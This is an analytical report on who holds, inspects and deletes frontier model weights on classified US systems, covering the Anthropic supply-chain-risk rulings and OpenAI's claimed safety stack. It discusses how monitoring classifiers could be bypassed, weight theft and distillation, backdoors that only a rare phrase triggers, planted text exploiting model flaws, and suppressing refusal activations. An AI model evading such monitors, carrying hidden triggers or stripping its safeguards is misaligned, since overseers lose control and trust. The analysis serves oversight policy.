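In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to arrange with its suppliers for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a main criterion when buying models. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters in September that quick replacement matters because the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week", and troops should not be stuck with one that has fallen behind, Vincent reported.

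If classified systems are to meet that target, many more files will have to move. To take an invented example, if three developers each released four models a year and the Pentagon installed every one at both Secret and Top Secret, there would be 24 deliveries a year, each with its own staging server, scan and test copy. Hosts also tend to keep the previous version for a while in case the new one fails. With two versions of three models at two levels, classified systems would hold 12 sets of weights at any time, not counting caches and backups. If one backup per delivery were overlooked during deletion, 24 extra copies would remain after a year. The total grows with every developer, level and release.

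Frequent replacement can also help prevent theft, but only if the host deletes the old version. If a host did this every quarter, a thief who needed 97 days to send out a model would not finish in time.

The Pentagon's 30-day target also affects how long known flaws remain in classified models. When a developer fixes a weakness in its commercial model, anyone who compares the old and new versions may be able to identify it. Even if the Pentagon meets its target, a classified system can keep running the old version for another 30 days, or longer if testing overruns. Everyone who types prompts into a classified system has a clearance, which rules out most attackers. But intelligence agencies also feed their models documents written by foreigners, and some could contain text meant to exploit the flaw. Shorter testing would deliver the fix sooner but be less likely to catch new faults.

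Testing at this point is also the government's main protection against a dishonest developer. A developer without access to a deployed model could change its behaviour only by delivering a different one, and a signature would not protect against this because the developer signs the models it delivers. The Pentagon argued in court that it could not trust Anthropic "to ensure the integrity of its models", but the judge found no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage them.

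The three nuclear laboratories have exchanged weights for their own model more often than any supplier is likely to. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that they trained jointly without pooling their data. Each laboratory trained the model on its own documents and sent out only the updated weights. Software averaged the three sets and returned the result for the next round. A memorandum between the laboratories covers how they transfer weights. Because the laboratories own the model, a leftover copy does not put a supplier's property at risk, but it could still be sensitive, since weights can retain traces of the training documents.

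### Removal

To remove a model, an administrator has to stop the service, delete the files and find the other copies. Deleting a file usually erases only the computer's record of where it is, and the data stay on the disk until something else overwrites them. Data on solid-state drives are harder to erase, because the drives spread data around to even out wear and keep spare areas that ordinary commands do not reach.

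The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three levels of media sanitisation. Clearing a drive means overwriting it with ordinary commands, which defeats simple recovery tools. Purging it makes recovery infeasible even in a well-equipped laboratory. Destroying it does the same and also leaves the drive unusable. If everything on a drive was encrypted from the start, one way to purge it is cryptographic erasure, which makes the data unreadable by wiping every copy of the key. Rules for classified drives are stricter. The National Security Agency's standard for a solid-state drive is to grind it into particles about two millimetres across.

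Shredding suits a single briefcase drive or a retired supercomputer. According to Keating, the average supercomputer now lasts about three to five years, so Venado, which Los Alamos inaugurated in 2024, may be due for retirement between 2027 and 2029. Shredding is poorly suited to a cloud region, because the provider may have spread one model over many drives that also hold other customers' files. The provider would more likely delete the files and wipe the encryption keys, then destroy each drive when it wears out.

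These rules exist to protect the government's information, but they also apply to drives that hold no secrets except the developer's own weights. Once such a drive has been part of a classified system, the developer cannot get it back and can at most obtain an assurance that someone has destroyed the weights.

That promise can take the form of a certificate. NIST's guidance includes a sample that records the drive's make and serial number, the method, and the names of the people who did the work and checked it. A certificate is good evidence about the drive it lists, but the host could still have honestly overlooked another drive that held the weights. To rely on the certificate, a developer would need a record of every place its weights had been since they arrived, including the scanning computer, the test system and the backup tapes.

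No such certificate is public for Claude. In September Michael said the move to other models was about 90% complete, but he was describing where work had moved and did not mention deleting files. In October a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help take Claude off the department's systems. Neither side has disclosed whether the Pentagon accepted or what the help would have included.

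Nothing is publicly known about what happened to Claude's weights on classified systems after October 2026. The hosts may have erased them or kept them for legitimate reasons. Intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon may still be customers, and the Pentagon and Anthropic were still in court, where parties often have to preserve evidence. An agency might also want to keep an old model to check how that model arrived at an earlier answer.

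## Who holds the weights and who can inspect them

While a copy of the weights is on a classified system, several organisations may have some kind of access to it. "Access to the model" can mean any of five powers:

- Sending prompts. A user types text and gets an answer, without any contact with the weights.
- Reading logs. A log records who asked what and how the model replied. Whoever runs the interface decides whether to keep one. Secure systems often delete questions and answers when a session ends, as German reports, and then there may be nothing to read.
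- Fine-tuning. Training the model on further examples changes its weights. A host can sell this as a service, so that the customer supplies the examples and uses the new model but never sees the file.
- Examining activations. These are the intermediate numbers that the model computes between the prompt and the answer. Researchers record them to look for patterns, such as one that appears whenever the model is about to refuse. They need to run their own software alongside the model.
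- Copying the weights. Anyone with a readable copy and enough chips can do all of the above on their own machines.

A party may have a power because the system's designers built it in, because a contract grants it, or because the party holds the files and machines, even if the designers and lawyers didn't intend it. A host with the weights on its own disks can physically exercise all five powers unless encryption prevents it.

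### Amazon's deployment accounts

AWS rents out other companies' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each region that offers Bedrock has one "Model Deployment Account" per developer, which the Bedrock team owns and runs. A cloud account is a separate set of storage and machines with its own access list. After a developer delivers its model to AWS, AWS copies the developer's software for running and training the model into the account. The developer cannot access the account or see any logs, prompts or answers.

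This protects customers by hiding their prompts from the company that trained the model. It also means the developer cannot check on the complete working copy it has given to another company. AWS calls this a "deep copy", a programming term for a copy that duplicates the contents instead of pointing to the original, so the developer could not disable it by deleting its own file. AWS explains what developers cannot do but does not say which of its own employees can open the accounts or read the weights.

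AWS also has Secret and Top Secret regions, which *Data protection* does not mention. Its description applies to every region where Bedrock is available, which, read literally, would include a classified region that offered it. This is weak evidence about classified regions, because AWS wrote the guide for the general public and may run those regions differently. Claude's first classified deployment, in 2024, also used a different AWS service, SageMaker, which lets customers run models from their own storage. If Palantir did so, it also had a copy of the weights.

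The litigation over Claude is better evidence about Pentagon systems. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's only role in deployment was to provide the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract). Cloud providers and the Pentagon then tested each new model before approving it. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests, and only responded to feedback and requests.

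Much of this comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who had an interest in the outcome. But the government did not rebut his account of access, and it relied on his description of the testing in its own argument. The finding is therefore strong for Claude, but it does not cover other developers or establish whether AWS, Palantir or the department holds the weights.

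### Who has which power

The matrix applies the five powers to one example of each arrangement. "Design" means the system provides or blocks the power. "Possession" means the party runs the machines and could probably use the power unless encryption stops it, whether or not its contract allows this. "Unknown" means only that the evidence cited so far gives no answer, though a contract or manual may well contain one.

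| Arrangement and party | Prompts | Logs | Fine-tuning | Activations | Copying weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government-only cloud: Bedrock's general design** | | | | | |
| Developer | No (design) | No (design) | No (design) | No (design) | No (design) |
| AWS, as host | Yes (possession) | Yes (possession) | Yes (possession) | Yes (possession) | Yes (possession) |
| Agency | Yes (design) | Its own users' activity (design) | Unknown | Unknown | Presumably no (design) |
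| **Classified region: Claude** | | | | | |
| Anthropic | No (design) | No (design) | No (design) | No (design) | No (design) |
| AWS, as host | Yes (possession) | Unknown | Yes (possession) | Yes (possession) | Yes (possession) |
| Palantir, as integrator | Yes (design) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pentagon | Yes (design), within limits (contract) | Unknown | Unknown | No, according to its lawyer | Unknown |
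| **Government-owned machine: o3 on Venado** | | | | | |
| OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Los Alamos, as host and user | Yes (design) | Yes (possession) | Yes (possession) | Yes (possession) | Yes (possession) |
| **Air-gapped hardware: Gemini, where Google runs the machines** | | | | | |
| Google, as developer and host | Yes (possession) | Unknown | Yes (possession) | Yes (possession) | Yes (possession) |
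| Agency | Yes (design) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

If the customer runs Google's air-gapped hardware itself, it has the machines, but it is unknown whether it can read the weights on them.

Contracts appear in only one cell of the matrix. Contracts between developers and hosts presumably forbid AWS from retraining or copying a customer's model for its own purposes, but their terms are unknown. A host may therefore be allowed to do less than holding the weights makes possible.

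The entries for developers cover only the deployed copy. Anthropic still has the original weights and can run, retrain and examine them on its own machines. It cannot see which classified prompts cause problems, so it may not know what to look for.

### Looking inside the model

At a hearing in July 2026, a government lawyer, James Harlow, argued that the Department of War can take a rifle apart to check that it was built to specification but cannot inspect a frontier model in the same way, while Anthropic has "privileged access". Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that this was true of every frontier developer. Both statements come from *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live blog that paraphrases much of what the lawyers said.

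Harlow's claim could mean that the department has no access to the weights, or that it has access but cannot make sense of them. If the department or a cooperative contractor has a readable copy, its engineers can record the activations. Interpreting them is much harder. Researchers can find some patterns that correspond to concepts or behaviours, but they have no method for proving that no others are hidden. The developer has advantages that do not come with the weights, since it knows what data it used, has earlier versions to compare and employs people who have studied the model for months.

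The tests that the US District Court for the Northern District of California described require only the ability to send prompts. They should catch common errors and unwanted refusals, but they could easily miss behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers.

Agencies that want to inspect a model's weights can instead use open models, whose developers publish them. The Pentagon's agreement with NVIDIA centres on one such family, Nemotron, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. An agency that runs Nemotron on its own machines can have all five powers and can hire outside specialists to help. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves security. He sells these models, but he is right that more people can check them. Those people would still have the same difficulty understanding what they found.

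### What the law allows an agency to do

An agency with a readable copy of a proprietary model on its own disks could use the file in many ways that its agreement with the developer may not permit.

The Pentagon's purchasing rules require it to buy commercial software under the licence the vendor normally offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal law or does not meet the department's needs. The government gets only the rights granted in the licence it buys under. For example, the terms OpenAI offers federal buyers through the reseller Carahsoft forbid customers to reverse engineer the service or the systems behind it. Customers also may not extract data except as the service permits or, with some exceptions, use the model's output to develop competing models.

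OpenAI wrote those terms for a hosted service, where customers never receive the weights. If they applied to weights stored on an agency's own machine, they would presumably forbid copying the weights to another system. Whether they would also forbid recording activations depends on how the contract defines reverse engineering. Los Alamos may have agreed to different terms for o3.

#### Defence data rights

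The Pentagon has other rules for software that a contractor develops specially for it. What the government may do then depends mainly on who paid for the development:

- If the government paid for all of it, it normally gets unlimited rights and can use, change or share the software as it likes.
- If both paid, it can normally use the software for government purposes, which includes giving it to other contractors for government work.
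- If the contractor paid, the government gets restricted rights. It can run the program on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it, but it has little freedom to pass it on.

Developers pay for their own base models, so under these rules an agency would probably have only restricted rights in them. If the government pays for fine-tuning, its rights depend on how the developer does it, because the rules allow different rights in separable parts of a program. An adapter (a small set of extra weights) is a separate file, so the government could have unlimited rights in it without gaining them in the base model. If the developer instead retrains the whole model, nobody can separate the part that the government paid for.

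It is also unclear whether weights count as software. The rules distinguish programs from databases, and a file of weights resembles both. It determines what the computer does, but it consists of numbers that a separate program reads.

These default rules may not apply to the Pentagon's frontier AI contracts. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's $200 million award was a prototype "other transaction agreement", a kind of deal that Congress has exempted from most procurement regulations. The standard data-rights clauses apply to such a deal only if the parties include them, so the agency's rights depend on what it negotiated with the developer.

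#### Trade secrets

A developer can claim its weights as a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives the developer little protection against a federal agency, because the Act exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies. The Act also does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, which is one reason vendors forbid it by contract.

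Other laws give the developer some protection. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, which the government must pay for if it takes them. A developer in a dispute with an agency is therefore more likely to win money than an order to return or delete the weights. The developer could bring an ordinary trade-secret suit against a host or integrator that misused the weights for its own purposes.

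A developer may not have a contract with the agency that uses its model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to the usage policy for Claude, and found that the policy was a purely contractual limit. If the Pentagon had broken the policy, Anthropic would first have had to find out, and its clearest legal claim might have been against its business partner.

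When a licence ends, the agency may still have working weights that it no longer has the right to use. Anthropic avoided an immediate conflict over this in 2026 by promising to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the Pentagon needed to switch and the government allowed it.

#### The Defense Production Act

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. He warned that if they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without its restrictions on use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before Hegseth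 called it a threat.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other work. It also let the government requisition property until Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The Act is therefore a poor legal basis for seizing model weights, though it might still support an order to deliver them.

Such an order would have made little technical difference to the copies of Claude that the Pentagon or its contractors already had. Anthropic could not shut them down, so the main obstacles to a forbidden use were the contract, which an order might have overridden, and the model's own refusals. The order would have mattered more for obtaining what the Pentagon did not have, such as later models, the labour of Anthropic's engineers and a version trained to refuse less often.

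It is doubtful that the Act reaches that far. Under its regulations, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were established terms and that it did not sell a version of Claude without them. The government could have answered that it wanted the same product with fewer conditions. Parloff reports that Harlow later told the court the department had never asked Anthropic for a special model. Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act applied.

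An agency that can read a model's weights might not need the developer's help to reduce refusals. Researchers have reduced refusals in open models with a small amount of further training, or by finding and suppressing the activations associated with refusal. An agency that tried this on a proprietary model would need skilled engineers and might break its licence. It might also damage the model in ways that its own tests did not reveal.

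### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced its awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI without mentioning intellectual property or custody (CDAO, 2025). In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents cover the original agreements with all four companies and later amendments.

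Under all four agreements, the companies can receive test datasets for defence uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, they provide access to their best language models and brief officials on performance, likely applications and future trends. The agreements also mention "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, and this refinement could include fine-tuning.

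According to The Intercept, the companies' side of this exchange consists of prompts and briefings. A performance briefing covers what the developer chose to measure, and does not let officials examine activations or copy weights. The Intercept does not report any terms on who owns a refined model, who has custody of its weights or how the host must secure them. The agreements may still contain such terms, in passages the article does not discuss or under the redactions.

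The government withheld descriptions of deliverables added to the agreements, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026. The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section, but they do not include those companies' contracts for classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for.

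The same amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that safety researchers with clearances will stay involved. A developer with no remote connection to its model may therefore still have employees near it, although they will not necessarily have permission to read logs or open the weights.

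Even the unredacted pages are uncertain evidence of what the parties signed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft.

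However, OpenAI agrees that the department proposed the wording. This suggests that officials expected the developer to change the model's behaviour, even if an agency with the weights could in principle have done so itself.

### Weights trained on classified data

In early 2026 the Pentagon was planning secure environments in which companies could train models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises an MIT Technology Review report that cited an unnamed US defence official. Training would combine a copy of the model with classified data in an accredited data centre. The department would first test this on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Training would produce separate military versions of the models, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

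The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Decoder does not report who would own the resulting weights or how officials would classify them. This is a plan described by one official, and it does not show that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

The weights of a model deployed without further training are identical to a file in the developer's own data centre. If the model is then trained on classified documents, its weights may contain parts of those documents, and the file itself could become classified, not just the drive it is stored on.

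US classification rules apply to information that the government owns, controls or has someone produce for it. Anyone who restates classified information or generates it in a new form must carry over its classification. Weights that can reproduce a secret report seem to count as a new form of that report. A cautious official would probably classify the whole file at the level of the most sensitive document used in training, because nobody can find and delete the specific numbers that contain the secret.

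The developer's uncleared employees could not then examine the new weights or take them back to their laboratory. Most of a developer's specialists probably have no clearance, and those who do would also need permission to see the specific data. If the model started giving strange answers, the developer could not reproduce the problem with its own copy, because the new version would exist only on the government's side.

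The developer would still have rights in the file after an official classified it as Secret. The file would still contain nearly everything that made the original model valuable. The developer could not retrieve or sell it without the government's approval, and the agency might need the developer's permission to give it to another contractor. An agreement could state in advance who owns the changes, who may run the model and who must destroy it when the licence ends.

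Classification would also limit who could use the model inside the government, because a model trained on many compartments might reveal secrets from any of them. Brian Raymond, the former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's assistant held all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, said the choice was between a model that contains too much information and one that cannot do its job. Agencies can avoid this dilemma by letting the model search documents instead of training it on them. They can also train a separate model for each compartment, but then they have more sets of weights to store and guard.

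The agency could reduce some of these problems by training an adapter on classified data and leaving the base weights unchanged. Only the adapter would then contain secrets, and the developer could still study an identical base model in its own laboratory. However, the developer could not reproduce a fault that the adapter caused, and the agency would have to train a new adapter whenever it installed a new generation of the base model.

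## What the developer can see and change after deployment

A developer that runs a model on its own servers monitors it for misuse and theft. Once a copy is on a classified network, the developer may be unable to monitor that copy for either.

### Monitoring for misuse and monitoring for theft

Misuse means that an authorized user uses the model for a forbidden purpose. The evidence is in the prompts, the answers and the pattern of an account's requests over time. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers use classifiers, usually smaller models that score how likely each prompt or answer is to break a rule. A high score can block the answer, alert a reviewer or just be logged.

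An administrator could steal the weights without ever prompting the model, but copying them to a drive leaves traces in the machines' own records, such as which account opened the files, how much data left the server, and who connected a drive or switched off a log. Whoever checks these records has to know what is normal. The software that runs the model reads all the weights each time it starts, but a backup account reading them all at three in the morning needs an explanation.

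Some thefts are visible in users' prompts. A user can send a model a very large number of questions and train an imitation on the answers, which copies many of the model's skills without access to its files. If the model can run commands, a user could also tell it to copy files from the machine it runs on.

After a developer hands over its weights and can no longer see the prompts, the host may still be monitoring the weight files. The host already has to record what its administrators do, because the same machines hold secret documents. But its alarms may be set to detect documents leaving, and an administrator copying a model to a test server looks like routine maintenance. Published accounts of the Pentagon's AI contracts do not specify who must check the records for theft of a developer's weights, or how soon the host must tell the developer about a theft.

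The court cases over Claude were about misuse and sabotage. They produced good evidence that Anthropic cannot monitor how the Pentagon uses its model, but that does not show that the weights are unguarded.

### What the Pentagon alleged

On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael signed off on a four-page memo that became the government's entire written case for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he made three technical claims:

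- Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it thought the Pentagon was crossing its "redlines".
- Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data.
- The model was a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector answered in sworn declarations that the company cannot monitor, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the model cannot drift because its weights are fixed. The government offered no evidence against this. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the case on 27 August, concluded that the fear of interference during an operation was "entirely unfounded".

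The government then relied on Michael's third claim, arguing that Anthropic could secretly change a future model before delivering it and that the change might be hard to detect. Lawfare describes this as a concern about undisclosed guardrails built into the company's products. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use it for and decides when to install a new one. The Pentagon had also audited its existing Anthropic technology and did not claim to have found anything malicious.

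The reply is weakest on testing, because prompts alone can miss a hidden behaviour. Lin's better point was that the same worry applies to any supplier. She found no reason to think Anthropic was more likely than other defence IT vendors to try to slip an unwanted function into an update. Signing the Pentagon's contract would not have removed the risk either, because a company that meant to tamper with its model could still do so after signing.

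Michael also cited two incidents. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Later, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

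If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, Anthropic wanted a say in some operations, but only its contract could have given it one. If officers had gone ahead without calling, Anthropic could not have stopped them and would probably not have found out.

### Monitoring in Claude Gov

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection for Anthropic's commercial Claude. Training makes the model refuse some requests. Safeguards around the model look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy.

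Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a much weaker second layer. Its safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or affect how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot read the scores. The court did not say who can, so the Pentagon or one of its contractors may be reviewing them, or they may go unread.

The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, though only by contract.

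Refusals trained into the weights are therefore the only active limit that Anthropic still imposes after delivery. They work without a connection to the company, but they depend on what can be inferred from a prompt. A request to summarise a thousand messages may not reveal whose messages they are or how an agency got them.

Anthropic knows little about how the US military uses its tools. In 2026, for example, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used them in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know, The Intercept reports. The Wall Street Journal had reported that US Central Command was using Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

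### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

Lin's case in California concerned a 2010 law on military IT purchases, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as referring to covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included an email about a possible contract in which Michael told Amodei, "I think we are very close here," on 4 March, the day after the formal designation.

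The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that Congress wrote this law to stop intentional sabotage by hostile actors. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges in May that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

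In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

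*Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support". Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude, and Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would manipulate the model's design to keep it from performing tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. As reported, his argument did not depend on remote access. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but he held that the law is concerned with what a company does and not why.

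Katsas also mentioned the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He more likely meant a model that refuses to continue than a kill switch, because he attributed the shutdowns to constraints on the model.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. Both rulings can stand partly because the two laws are worded differently. The 2018 Act refers to "any person", while the older law refers to "an adversary", and the 2018 Act covers manipulation of a product's design as well as sabotage. Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot reach its deployed models is compatible with the majority's reasoning, because the company makes its design choices before delivery.

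If a disclosed refusal can count as manipulation, the majority's reasoning could apply to other developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. But the court may have meant something narrower, because Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News report, says the majority relied on Claude's built-in restrictions together with the unresolved contract dispute.

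Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the Act does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that justifies a blacklisting. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026) reports that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude off its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies may still buy it, because Lin blocked President Trump's government-wide ban. She also blocked Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. On 13 October, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government had appealed an earlier injunction in California, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit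 ruled.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement on classified systems on 27 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". In a post on 28 February, the company claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

The post describes three protections. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those on a drone). OpenAI runs the safety stack, the classifiers and filters around the model, and has full discretion over it. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, including by "running and updating classifiers".

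| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's February 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer see prompts? | No | Not stated |
| Classifiers | Record a risk score for each prompt; Anthropic cannot read it | OpenAI says it runs and updates them |
| Can the safeguards block a request? | No, apart from the model's own refusals | Not stated, though OpenAI's "full discretion" suggests they can |
| Can the developer shut the model down? | No | Not stated; OpenAI says it could terminate the contract |
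| Main limits on use | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with specific limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions |
| Evidence | Sworn statements that the government did not rebut | The company's description and extracts from the contract |

OpenAI wrote that other developers had weakened their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's later description of Anthropic's Claude Gov fits that claim fairly well.

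The evidence for OpenAI's own safeguards is weaker. The contract extracts in its post cover what the Pentagon may do with the system but do not mention the safety stack, logs or OpenAI's staff. The Pentagon blacked out the "System Oversight" section in The Intercept's copy of the amendment. That section might give OpenAI the powers the company describes, or it might give oversight to the government.

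Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was writing about a competitor that had just announced a Pentagon deal, hours after his own company lost one. His opinion is therefore not strong evidence, but he does know what a developer can and cannot do on a classified network.

The limits in the contract also depend on the law. The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says these limits refer to the rules as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen them. The published wording supports this for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. But the reference to "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date, so if the Pentagon changed its policy, lawyers could argue over which version applies.

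On 2 March the two sides amended their agreement to ban intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This may not affect purchases from Microsoft, which has offered OpenAI's models to intelligence agencies in its Top Secret cloud since 2025. It is also unclear whether the agreement applies to Los Alamos, which belongs to the Department of Energy and runs OpenAI's weights on its own supercomputer.

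### What "independently verify" could mean

OpenAI can verify how the Pentagon uses its models only if several things work on a network that most OpenAI employees cannot access.

The classifiers would run on the same classified machines as the model, and they must receive its prompts and answers to check them. Whoever administers those machines could probably route some requests around the classifiers, unless the system's design prevents it or OpenAI's staff check for it. It also matters whether every application goes through the same safety stack, since a contractor's software might send the model thousands of requests that no person typed.

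Someone then has to read the results. Suppose users send a million prompts a day and ten break the rules. A classifier that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand would produce about 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1% of them real violations. At five minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take 84 hours every day. The reviewers would need clearances and permission to see material on each subject, because an alert about a classified prompt normally contains classified information. If the government does not give OpenAI's researchers that permission, government staff would have to review the alerts, and the verification would not be independent.

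Even a reviewer who can read everything may be unable to recognise a violation. The surveillance clause forbids intentional and deliberate monitoring of Americans, so she would need to know who the people in the data are and what the analyst intended. For the weapons clause, she would need to know whether the rules require human control and whether a person exercised it, possibly in another system after the model has answered.

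OpenAI argues that its cloud-only rule prevents fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model at the edge. This is plausible for a drone that must steer itself without a radio link. But a model in a data centre can still pick targets and send them to a weapon over a network, so the rule makes this use harder but does not prevent it.

Classifiers are easier to update than the main model because they can be much smaller, so they transfer to the classified side quickly, but each update still needs a scan and usually someone's approval. If the host or the Pentagon can delay or reject an update, OpenAI does not have full control of its safety stack in practice. Its engineers would also have trouble using a classifier's real mistakes to improve it, because they could not take classified prompts back to their own laboratory. Cleared staff could retrain it inside the network if they had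 enough chips and permission to use the data.

What the reviewers learn has to reach someone who can act on it. A cleared researcher who sees a violation cannot lawfully describe it to colleagues who lack a clearance. She might be able to tell a cleared executive if the government agrees that he needs to know. Officials could also approve an unclassified summary, such as a monthly count of alerts, but they would control what OpenAI finds out. US law generally protects employees of defence contractors who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress. Such a report could start an investigation, but the company would not necessarily learn of the violation.

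OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation is to terminate the contract. To do that, the company would have to learn of the violation and explain its decision without revealing secrets. If its staff do run the safety stack, they may also be able to block requests in the meantime, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. "Independently verify" is therefore believable only in the sense that cleared OpenAI staff may check some uses with the government's permission. OpenAI has not published enough to support a stronger claim.

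### The dispute over refusal rates

Classifiers are less useful if the model has been trained to comply with nearly every request. In two documents that the Pentagon released to The Intercept, OpenAI was asked to minimise how often its model refused military requests.

The Pentagon and OpenAI told The Intercept that the documents were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans added that the final contract reflects the company's announced red lines. The matter will probably stay unresolved until someone releases the signed contract.

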